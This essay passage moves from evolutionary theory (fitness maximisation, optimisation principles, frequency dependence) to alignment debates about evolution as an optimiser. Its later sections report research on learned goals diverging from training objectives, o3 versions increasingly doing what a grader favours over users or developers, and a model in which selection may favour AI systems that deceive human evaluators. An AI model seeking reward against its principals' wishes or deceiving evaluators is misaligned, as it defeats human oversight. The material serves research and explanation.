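Grafen's broad interpretation is that selection "always changes gene frequencies in the direction of increasing inclusive fitness". Inclusive fitness counts an organism's own reproduction plus its effects on the reproduction of its relatives, weighted by how closely they are related. Grafen's original proof excluded social interactions, but a later version allows them by making inclusive fitness the quantity to maximise. Both versions assume that there is no mutation, all individuals face the same environment and fitness does not depend on frequency. Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested removing the last assumption by counting the population's make-up as part of the environment. The best phenotype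 can then change from one generation to the next.

Birch accepts the proofs but denies that they establish MAX-C, because a stable equilibrium is not the same as an absence of scope and potential. At the sickle-cell equilibrium, both alleles have an average fitness of 0.911, so their frequencies stay constant. But individuals still differ in fitness, so some hypothetical score varies with fitness, and there is scope for selection. Conversely, if everyone in a population carries exactly one sickle-cell allele, everyone has the best phenotype, so there is neither scope nor potential. Yet with random mating, half of the next generation will have either no copies or two, and selection will start to change the allele frequencies. Grafen drew attention to such cases and conceded that they call the meaning and value of the links into question.

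Grafen cannot use Hammerstein's reply to the sickle-cell problem, because Grafen's models exclude the mutation that would move the population away from the sickle-cell equilibrium. In *Fitness maximization*, a companion chapter, Birch suggests a more sympathetic reading, in which Grafen may be using a different definition of equilibrium that excludes any state where some organisms are suboptimal. A version of MAX-C is true under that definition, but the proofs do not establish whether evolution tends to reach such an equilibrium.

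This is also why the links don't support MAX-D. In rock-paper-scissors competition, each type spreads when it is fitter than average, so the third link holds at every moment, but the population can still cycle forever.

Birch thinks optimality models are still a good way to find hypotheses, but the hypotheses need testing against the genetics before anyone treats them as knowledge. Biologists seldom know the genetics behind a complex behaviour, so when they use these models they bet that they can predict its evolution without knowing the genetics. When a trait seems close to optimal, a biologist can work backwards and ask what mating system, mutation rate or stable environment allowed selection to bring it there.

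### When evolution maximises a function of the trait

*When Does Evolution Optimise?* (Metz, Mylius and Diekmann, 2008) defines an optimisation principle as a function $\psi(X)$ of the trait $X$ alone whose maximum predicts where evolution ends, whatever limits we place on the available traits. The definition assumes that genetic constraints don't affect the outcome.

The answer depends on invasion fitness, written $\rho(X,E)$, which is the long-run growth rate of a rare type with trait $X$ in the environment $E$ that the resident population has created. "Environment" here includes other members of the species. An optimisation principle exists exactly when we can find functions $\psi$ and $\varphi$ such that

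$$\operatorname{sign}\rho(X,E)=\operatorname{sign}\big[\psi(X)+\varphi(E)\big].$$

One number, $\psi$, must summarise the trait, and another, $\varphi$, the quality of the environment. A rare type must grow when their sum is positive and shrink when it is negative. Residents neither grow nor shrink in the long run, so their sum is zero. A mutant can therefore invade only if its $\psi$ is at least as high as theirs, and it does invade if its $\psi$ is higher. Each takeover raises $\psi$ and lowers $\varphi$, so evolution ends with the type that has the highest possible $\psi$, in an environment with the lowest possible $\varphi$.

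Metz and colleagues' example is a bird population with a limited number of nest sites. Let there be 100 sites, which the birds that survive the winter obtain at random. Those without a site leave, and those with one raise $M$ young each. Half of all birds, old and young, survive the next winter. If $n$ birds compete for the sites, a type multiplies each year by

$$\frac{100}{n}\times(1+M)\times\frac12 .$$

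A population that raises four young per nest settles at $n=250$. At that size, a mutant that raises five multiplies by 1.2 a year and takes over. The population then settles at $n=300$, where the old type would multiply by only 0.83. The type that raises more young always wins, so $M$ is an optimisation principle. Evolution has maximised the number of young per nest, but the residents' growth factor is 1 both before and after the takeover, and the chance of finding a nest has fallen from 40% to 33%.

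Mylius and Diekmann (1995) pointed out in *On Evolutionarily Stable Life Histories, Optimization and the Need to Be Specific* that the quantity evolution maximises also depends on how crowding acts. Suppose that, without crowding, a fast type breeds once, at age one, and leaves two offspring, while a slow type breeds once, at age two, and leaves three. Assume the population settles to a steady size.

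If crowding kills the same fraction of newborns of both types, the slow type wins. A slow population grows until a third of newborns survive, and a rare fast mutant then leaves only two thirds of an offspring on average. Selection then maximises lifetime offspring number, usually written $R_0$. If crowding instead adds the same risk of death every year, the fast type wins. A fast population grows until half of its members survive each year, and a rare slow mutant, which has to survive two years, then leaves $3\times\tfrac14=0.75$ offspring on average. In this case selection maximises the uncrowded growth rate $r$, which is $\ln 2\approx0.69$ for the fast type and $(\ln3)/2\approx0.55$ for the slow one.

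Each kind of crowding meets the condition by itself, but both together can break it. Suppose a fast population is crowded with newborns, while a slow one has more older individuals, which keep an infection going that can kill at any age. The table gives one set of survival rates that would hold each population steady:

| Residents | Newborns that survive crowding | Survival per year | Offspring of a resident | Offspring of a rare mutant of the other type |
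|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 67% | 75% | 1.00 | 1.13 |
| Slow | 93% | 60% | 1.00 | 1.11 |

The fast and slow types can each invade the other. An optimisation principle would have to rank each above the other, so none exists. The feedback now works through two numbers that favour different types, and no single measure of environmental quality can replace them. In *The Enigma of Frequency-Dependent Selection*, Heino, Metz and Kaitala (1997) call the number of variables needed to describe such feedback its dimension.

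Metz and Geritz (2016), in *Frequency dependence 3.0*, restate the condition in terms of which types can invade which. An optimisation principle requires that no two types can each invade the other, no two can each keep the other out, and no three form a rock-paper-scissors loop. Exact ties need extra care. Only the signs of the invasion fitnesses matter, so these are requirements for a consistent ranking, not for exact heights. When the ranking exists, $\psi$ is a Lyapunov function for the sequence of takeovers. For small mutations, the selection gradient points the same way as the gradient of $\psi$, although its length may differ.

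A population can have a potential without an optimisation principle, because a potential can depend on the frequencies of traits, whereas an optimisation principle ranks the traits themselves. For example, hawks and doves can each invade the other, so no function of behaviour alone predicts the outcome, but selection still increases $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the frequency of hawks.

Metz and Geritz consider optimisation principles "exceedingly rare" in realistic models, and Rohr and Loeuille (2022) also conclude that evolution only rarely optimises. Both are judgements about models, not counts of natural populations. Metz and colleagues note that the principles are fairly common in the models people actually devise, which may explain why optimisation seems more general than it is. Even when a principle exists, it may reveal little about the biology. Their companion paper, *Even in the odd cases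 when evolution optimizes*, shows that age at maturity can evolve differently depending on which part of the life cycle the ecological feedback affects.

### Bourrat's larger population

If frequency dependence is common and breaks the link between selection and improvement, complex adaptations such as eyes need explaining. Bourrat explains them by considering a larger population. In a local population, whose members regularly interact, a type's fitness may change as the mix of types changes. A global population consists of many local ones, possibly of different species, that seldom affect one another. Bourrat argues that an allele's average effect across all these local populations is nearly constant, so selection at the global level barely depends on frequency.

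Like Fisher, Bourrat splits the change in mean fitness into the additive genetic variance and a part due to changes in the alleles' average effects. If an allele's effect is averaged over very many local populations, a change in any one population hardly alters it. The variance then accounts for most of the change in mean fitness, so mean fitness rises. Bourrat treats this rise as an imperfect but adequate stand-in for adaptation. Averaging over many populations also fits how biologists often study adaptations, by comparing many populations or species that share a structure.

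Averaging over local populations can fail because they can all change in the same direction at the same time, even if they never interact. Suppose an allele has an advantage of 3% in populations where it is rare and a disadvantage of 1% where it is common. With equal numbers of each kind of population, the average is an advantage of 1%. But if the allele becomes common in all of them, the average becomes a disadvantage of 1%. Likewise, if hawks spread through a thousand separate populations of doves at once, mean fitness falls in each population and therefore in the whole. The averaging works only while the variety of local conditions stays much the same. That assumption may be reasonable for a trait that is useful almost everywhere, such as good eyesight, but it is much less so for a trait whose value depends mainly on what rivals are doing.

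## Whether evolution should count as an optimiser in AI alignment arguments

Biologists argue about which quantity selection maximises, if any. In AI alignment, "optimiser" usually has a narrower meaning. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans, parameters or other outputs for those that score well on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on its internal process, not its results. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though it keeps water in a bottle, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap does none.

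Hubinger and colleagues use the definition to describe a risk in training AI. A learning algorithm searches for a model that scores well on some objective, such as reward. The model it finds may also be an optimiser, and its objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. It could learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and would score equally well either way. The difference would show up only in a maze where the doors are another colour.

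Their example from outside computing is evolution, which they treat, to a first approximation, as an optimiser that selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness. Most organisms only follow rules of thumb that selection has favoured. Humans also make plans, but seldom with the aim of spreading their genes, and some decide not to have children. In a footnote, they call the comparison an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof, but say it probably won't survive intense scrutiny.

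### Fowler's objections and Byrnes's replies

Fowler gave three arguments that evolution doesn't fit this definition. The first, which Fowler labelled weak, was that a bottle cap's designer is separate from the cap, but nothing separate from a population does the evolving. The second was that evolution has no explicitly represented objective. A programmer can point to the loss function in a training program, but no single place in nature holds a definition of fitness. The third was that evolution isn't conservative, from which Fowler inferred that it has no underlying goal, because it can go round in circles like the ball in the Lazy River. The evidence that evolution can loop was the side-blotched lizard's cycle, which may have other causes.

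Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied that any two things being compared will differ, and that a difference matters only if someone's argument relies on it. Alignment writers typically point out that humans care about love and friendship but generally not about their genetic fitness. Byrnes thought that the drives behind love and friendship were stable local optima in early humans, so cycles elsewhere in evolution don't affect this point. He also knew of no argument that depends on evolution being a separate system.

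As for explicit objectives, Byrnes pointed out that a program can optimise without containing one. The example was a line of code that replaces $y$ with

$$y\left(1.5-\frac{x y^2}{2}\right).$$

Running this line repeatedly brings $y$ closer to $1/\sqrt{x}$. If $x$ is 4 and $y$ starts at 0.4, the next values are 0.472, 0.498 and 0.49998, and the limit is 0.5. The error shrinks every time, although the program never calculates it. Similarly, the replicator equation with fixed fitnesses follows from births and deaths alone, yet mean fitness rises under it.

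Byrnes suspected that Hubinger and colleagues had asked for an explicit objective in order to exclude objectives that people invent after the fact. For any trained model, you can define a function that equals 1 for exactly that model and 0 for every other, then say that training maximised it. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point when they note that a bottle cap is perfect at the task of behaving like a bottle cap. Byrnes suggested the looser requirement that the objective be fairly easy to work out from the mechanism of the process, without simulating the whole process to see where it ends.

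By this standard, evolution is an optimiser in only some populations. Mean fitness qualifies as the quantity being optimised when fitnesses are fixed, and so does the product of the frequencies in rock-paper-scissors when wins outweigh losses. Wang and colleagues' landscape does not qualify, because they could draw it only after following each path to its end. In zero-sum rock-paper-scissors, no function of the frequencies rises strictly, so none qualifies.

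Byrnes also asked whether AlphaZero was an optimiser. AlphaZero is a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its opponent changed whenever it did, so the best way to play kept changing too. You could say its objective was always checkmate, but you could equally say evolution's objective is always inclusive fitness.

Fowler conceded in response that AlphaZero's training should count as optimisation under any reasonable definition, and that similar training on a different game could get stuck in a loop. Fowler therefore gave up the idea that evolution is different in kind from other optimisers, but still thought that the definition's demand for an explicit representation needed changing. Evolution also still differed from AlphaZero's training in one way, because a programmer can edit the rule that defines checkmate but fitness has no such rule.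 You could only change the environment and see which organisms evolve.

### Learning processes that have no potential

Machine learning is a good place to test the inference from "no potential" to "no goal", because engineers write the goals down. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one neural network (the generator) makes fake images, and another (the discriminator) is trained to tell them from real ones. A commenter on Fowler's post described how the two can loop. The generator finds an image that fools the discriminator, the discriminator learns to reject it, the generator switches to another, and eventually the generator returns to the first.

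A minimal version gives each network one parameter, $x$ for the generator and $y$ for the discriminator. Suppose that the generator tries to lower $xy$ and the discriminator tries to raise it. If both follow their own gradients, then

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x,$$

which is the circling field. Each network has an explicit objective and takes the steepest route towards it, yet the pair has no potential and never settles.

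*Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) measures how far a group of learners departs from having a potential. It subtracts the closest gradient field from their combined update and calls the typical size of the remainder the "non-potentiality". For the spiral with velocity $(-x-y,\ x-y)$, the remainder is the circling part, $(-y,x)$, and its root-mean-square length on a disc of radius 1 is about 0.71. The paper's training method follows only the gradient part, which would turn the spiral into a straight line to the centre. The minimal adversarial pair has no gradient part, so under this method it would not move at all.

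Self-play has a similar difficulty. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, a player's average score against an exact copy of itself is always zero, however good it becomes, just as mean fitness is always zero in zero-sum rock-paper-scissors. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) credits self-play with superhuman chess and Go, but warns that players can cycle through strategies and forget how to beat their earlier selves. One remedy, fictitious self-play, picks opponents at random from all previous versions. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) also uses a pool of past versions, but gives more weight to recent ones. Natural selection has no such pool, and the late yeast strain that lost to its ancestor descended from cells that had not competed with that ancestor for hundreds of generations.

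A changing opponent can also help. *Search Self-play* (2025) trains one AI agent to set tasks and another to solve them. When only the solver learned, its reward soon levelled off near 0.9 because it had mastered the fixed setter's tasks. Training both gave the highest average score. *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (2025) uses one language model for both roles, partly because training two separate adversaries is known to be unstable.

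### Feedback from people

Fowler also imagined a language model whose human raters prefer light prose after reading dense jargon, and formal writing after reading light prose. These preferences need not produce a cycle. If there are only two styles and the raters respond to the current mix, the state has one dimension, so a potential exists, and the model settles on a mixture, as in the case of the birds that hunt the common colour. A cycle would require a third style, a delay in the raters' response or updates large enough to overshoot.

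Developers often put a reward model between the raters and the language model. The raters compare pairs of responses, the reward model learns to give each response a score, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. The usual reward model assumes that the log-odds of a rater preferring one response to another equal the difference between the two responses' scores, so its log-odds must sum to zero around any loop of comparisons.

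Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. Each comparison has log-odds of 0.41, so the sum around the loop is 1.22. The reward model fits these preferences best by giving all three responses the same score, which predicts an even split in every comparison. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) and *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) criticise this restriction. They describe an alternative in which two models compete to produce the response that people prefer, and training aims for a Nash equilibrium, which in this example is an equal mixture of A, B and C. Standard training with human feedback has a fixed target because the reward model cannot represent cycles, even if people's preferences contain them.

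*Recovering Hidden Reward in Diffusion-Based Policies* (2026) comes close to Fowler's inference. It tries to recover a reward from a vector field that an AI system has learned, and points out that if the field isn't conservative, the reward is ill-defined and the field can imply circular preferences. The paper therefore allows only conservative fields. That makes sense if you want to know the reward, but a process can have a definite end without a well-defined reward, as the spiral does when it reaches the origin.

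### An update that is the gradient of nothing

Policy-gradient methods train an agent by adjusting the parameters that determine how likely it is to choose each action. They usually discount the future, multiplying a reward by a factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, for each step of delay. The exact gradient of the discounted total uses $\gamma$ twice, to discount the rewards that follow each decision and to give later decisions less weight. Many programs leave out the second use. Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, prove that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any function.

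Their example has two decisions in a row, and the agent earns a reward of 1 only if it makes both correctly. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities of the correct choices, each controlled by its own parameter, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$. On average, the update is

$$\frac{d\theta_1}{dt}=\gamma\,\frac{\partial(p_1p_2)}{\partial\theta_1},\qquad \frac{d\theta_2}{dt}=\frac{\partial(p_1p_2)}{\partial\theta_2}.$$

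The two cross-derivatives differ by a factor of $\gamma$, so the update fails the ordinary derivative test. But the probability of success, $p_1p_2$, still always rises. If $\gamma$ is not zero, it is also a potential when we count a change in $\theta_1$ as $1/\sqrt\gamma$ times as long as an equal change in $\theta_2$. Selection with fixed fitnesses likewise failed the ordinary test but passed with a different metric.

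In another of their examples, one parameter controls the agent's choice between two actions in every situation, and $\gamma$ is zero. Compared with the bad action, the good one earns 2 more at the first step, 4 less at the second and 200 more at the third. The update considers only the immediate reward of each decision, so it counts the 2 and the −4 but not the 200, and favours the bad action. The agent approaches the worst possible policy, whether we count all the rewards or, as $\gamma=0$ implies, only the first. Yet this process has a potential, since it has only one parameter. The potential is $-2p$, where $p$ is the probability of the good action, and training climbs it by making the good action less likely.

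So the update without an ordinary potential improves the agent, while the update with one ruins it. The lack of a potential therefore doesn't show that a process has no goal, and a potential need not match the goal the engineers intended. Nota and Thomas also mention temporal-difference learning, a standard method of predicting future reward. Its average update is not generally a gradient, but in simple settings it converges to predictions with a known limit on their error. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) suggests viewing the common policy-gradient update as a biased approximation to the gradient of the undiscounted total reward.

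Other popular methods do have a potential. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, study language models that earn a reward for each correct answer. They show that several training methods climb, on average, a function of the probability $p$ of answering correctly:

| Method | Function of $p$ | Gain from 1% to 2%, relative to the gain from 50% to 51% |
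|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method | $p$ | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers | approximately $\ln p$ | 35 |
| GRPO, which compares answers to the same question | approximately $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 4 |

All three functions rise with $p$, so for a single question, a higher $p$ is better under every method. With many questions, the methods differ in how much weight they give the hard ones.

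A small change to the update can remove the potential. Some methods divide each attempt's contribution by its length so that long attempts don't dominate. Schwab (2026), in *Ascent Conditions for Length-Normalized Single-Rollout Policy Updates*, gives an example in which 10% of attempts fail after 100 steps, 10% succeed after one step and 80% succeed after 100 steps. Per unit of step size, the expected update raises the probability of quick success by 0.0014 and of failure by 0.0003, and lowers the probability of slow success by 0.0017. This makes the agent slightly worse, and the update has no ordinary potential in this example.

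Schwab treats whether a potential exists and whether reward improves as separate questions. If training could adjust every outcome's probability freely and followed the Shahshahani metric, it would obey a replicator equation and could not make success less likely in this example. In a larger simulation, the length-adjusted method's average reward started at 0.855 and fell by 0.004 over the first 512 attempts, while the ordinary method's rose by 0.021. After 8,192 attempts, the length-adjusted method was ahead, at 0.971 against 0.955.

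### What each use of evolution requires

We can now apply Byrnes's question, whether an argument relies on the difference, to the claims that alignment writers support with evolution.

| Claim | What it requires | Would evolutionary cycles undermine it? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection for a result need not produce agents that want it | Types that achieved the result spread at the time | No |
| Selection for one trait can change others | The traits were correlated while selection acted | No |
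| AI abilities may jump as human abilities did | AI training shares the cause of the human jump | No |
| Later AI systems will beat all earlier ones | A consistent ranking of systems | Yes |
| Selection among AI systems has a predictable endpoint | A consistent ranking, and a reason why gains last | Yes |

The claim about what agents want depends only on local selection. Genes that helped our ancestors reproduce became more common, yet the resulting people seldom aim to maximise their reproduction. The claim doesn't rely on comparing those people with distant ancestors, so it would hold even for a population going round a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Sourbut's proof that small mutations follow the local gradient on average is stronger than the claim requires. The comparison with natural selection in Yudkowsky and Soares's book also depends only on local selection, insofar as it concerns what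 AI systems will end up wanting.

Evolution isn't the only possible example. Answering CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), Byrnes called it a perfectly fine one, but said that anyone who thinks it carries too much baggage can use others. Machine learning now provides many. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall an agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tested agents from over 100 training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments, and describe unintended goals outside training as a frequent problem.

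AI systems may still learn to seek reward, however. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of training and taught each that its grader favoured one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader favoured. Apollo Research, which ran the study with OpenAI, concludes that reinforcement learning can increase reward-seeking as training goes on. *Physics of RL*, a post about a toy model, suggests that this is more likely when the training tasks are more varied. A plausible reason is that thinking about reward helps on every task, while a habit suited to one task helps only on that task. The human example therefore shows that an optimiser's product can have aims other than the one it was optimised for, but it is little evidence of how often this will happen in AI.

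Side effects of selection are also easier to study in AI systems than in animals. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. In later tests, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion if the suggestions during training had been right at least half the time, and ignored them if they had been right 25% of the time or less. The 25% threshold makes sense for questions with four options, since copying a suggestion beats guessing only if the suggestion is right more than a quarter of the time.

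Soubki and colleagues tracked this habit with the Price equation, treating the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability as that response's relative fitness. Their estimates of the total change were within 0.033 of the measured values. Like Frank's law, the equation holds for any change, so the agreement shows only that they estimated its terms well. They call the equation an accounting tool and say that forecasting would require further assumptions, but a claim about side effects needs only the accounting.

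### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares used evolution to argue for a "sharp left turn", a sudden growth in AI abilities that existing safety methods fail to keep up with. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, summarises such arguments as follows. Evolution is a slow process that built a much faster one, the human brain, and human abilities then grew far beyond anything evolution had built in directly. Training might likewise create something inside an AI system that gains abilities much faster than training can add them.

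Pope replies that the human jump came from culture passing on some of what each brain learns, which in most species is lost at death. A brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Even if culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of that learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers don't train a system for billions of steps, delete it and keep only a slight change to the design of the next one, so AI can't make a comparable jump by starting to preserve learning that used to be lost. Pope accepts that progress could still become very fast if AI systems help with AI research or seek out their own training data, but expects a less abrupt change that developers can study as it happens.

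Neither side of this dispute needs evolution to have a potential function. They disagree about whether AI training shares the cause of the human jump, and we couldn't learn that from a ranking of evolutionary states. Fowler thought that Soares could have avoided a long argument by making the case without evolution, but agreed that the objections about separate systems, explicit objectives and cycles do not count against the sharp left turn.

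The dispute depends mainly on which parts of biology and AI correspond. CuriousApe11 suggested that gradient descent is more like learning inside a brain than like natural selection, which shaped the brain's structure and learning rules. Byrnes largely agreed. Charlie Steiner replied that future AI systems may do much more learning about how to learn, in which case evolution could be the better comparison.

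Pope also argues that human indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence that AI systems will be misaligned. The argument about culture does not support this claim. If the cause of the human jump is absent from AI, we have no reason to expect the same jump, but selection for genetic fitness still produced humans who want other things.

### Predicting where selection will lead

Claims about endpoints need much more support. They are most secure within a single training run, where the reward function stays fixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to predict how behaviours will change during reinforcement learning, based on how common a behaviour is beforehand and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. Under this model, average reward rises at a rate proportional to the standard deviation of reward among responses to the same prompt. The rule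 for fixed fitnesses uses the variance, which becomes the standard deviation here because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With a single constant fitted on one run, the equation predicted the gains in reward across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

Predictions over many generations of AI systems are harder. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers AI systems that design their own successors while humans decide how much computing power each receives. A program's fitness is its share of that computing power, and it depends only on the program, so all programs have a consistent ranking. But this ranking doesn't determine whether fitness will rise or fall along a lineage. If each program designs a single successor slightly less fit than itself, fitness declines with each generation and could fall to zero.

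Harris therefore adds two assumptions: fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, whose descendants are all just like it. Locked copies preserve the gains of successful programs, and Harris proves that fitness then converges to the highest value the lineage can reach. This convergence may be undesirable, because if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of its real ability, selection favours deception as well as ability. Harris suggests that objective tests would carry less of this risk than human judgement.

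The model leaves out communication between AI systems and how programs respond to each other. If a program's success depended on its rivals, its fitness would no longer be a fixed number, and a consistent ranking of programs might not exist. A lineage could then keep beating its latest competitors and still lose to one of its own early versions, as the yeast did. Developers can check for this more easily than biologists, because they can store old models and run them against new ones.
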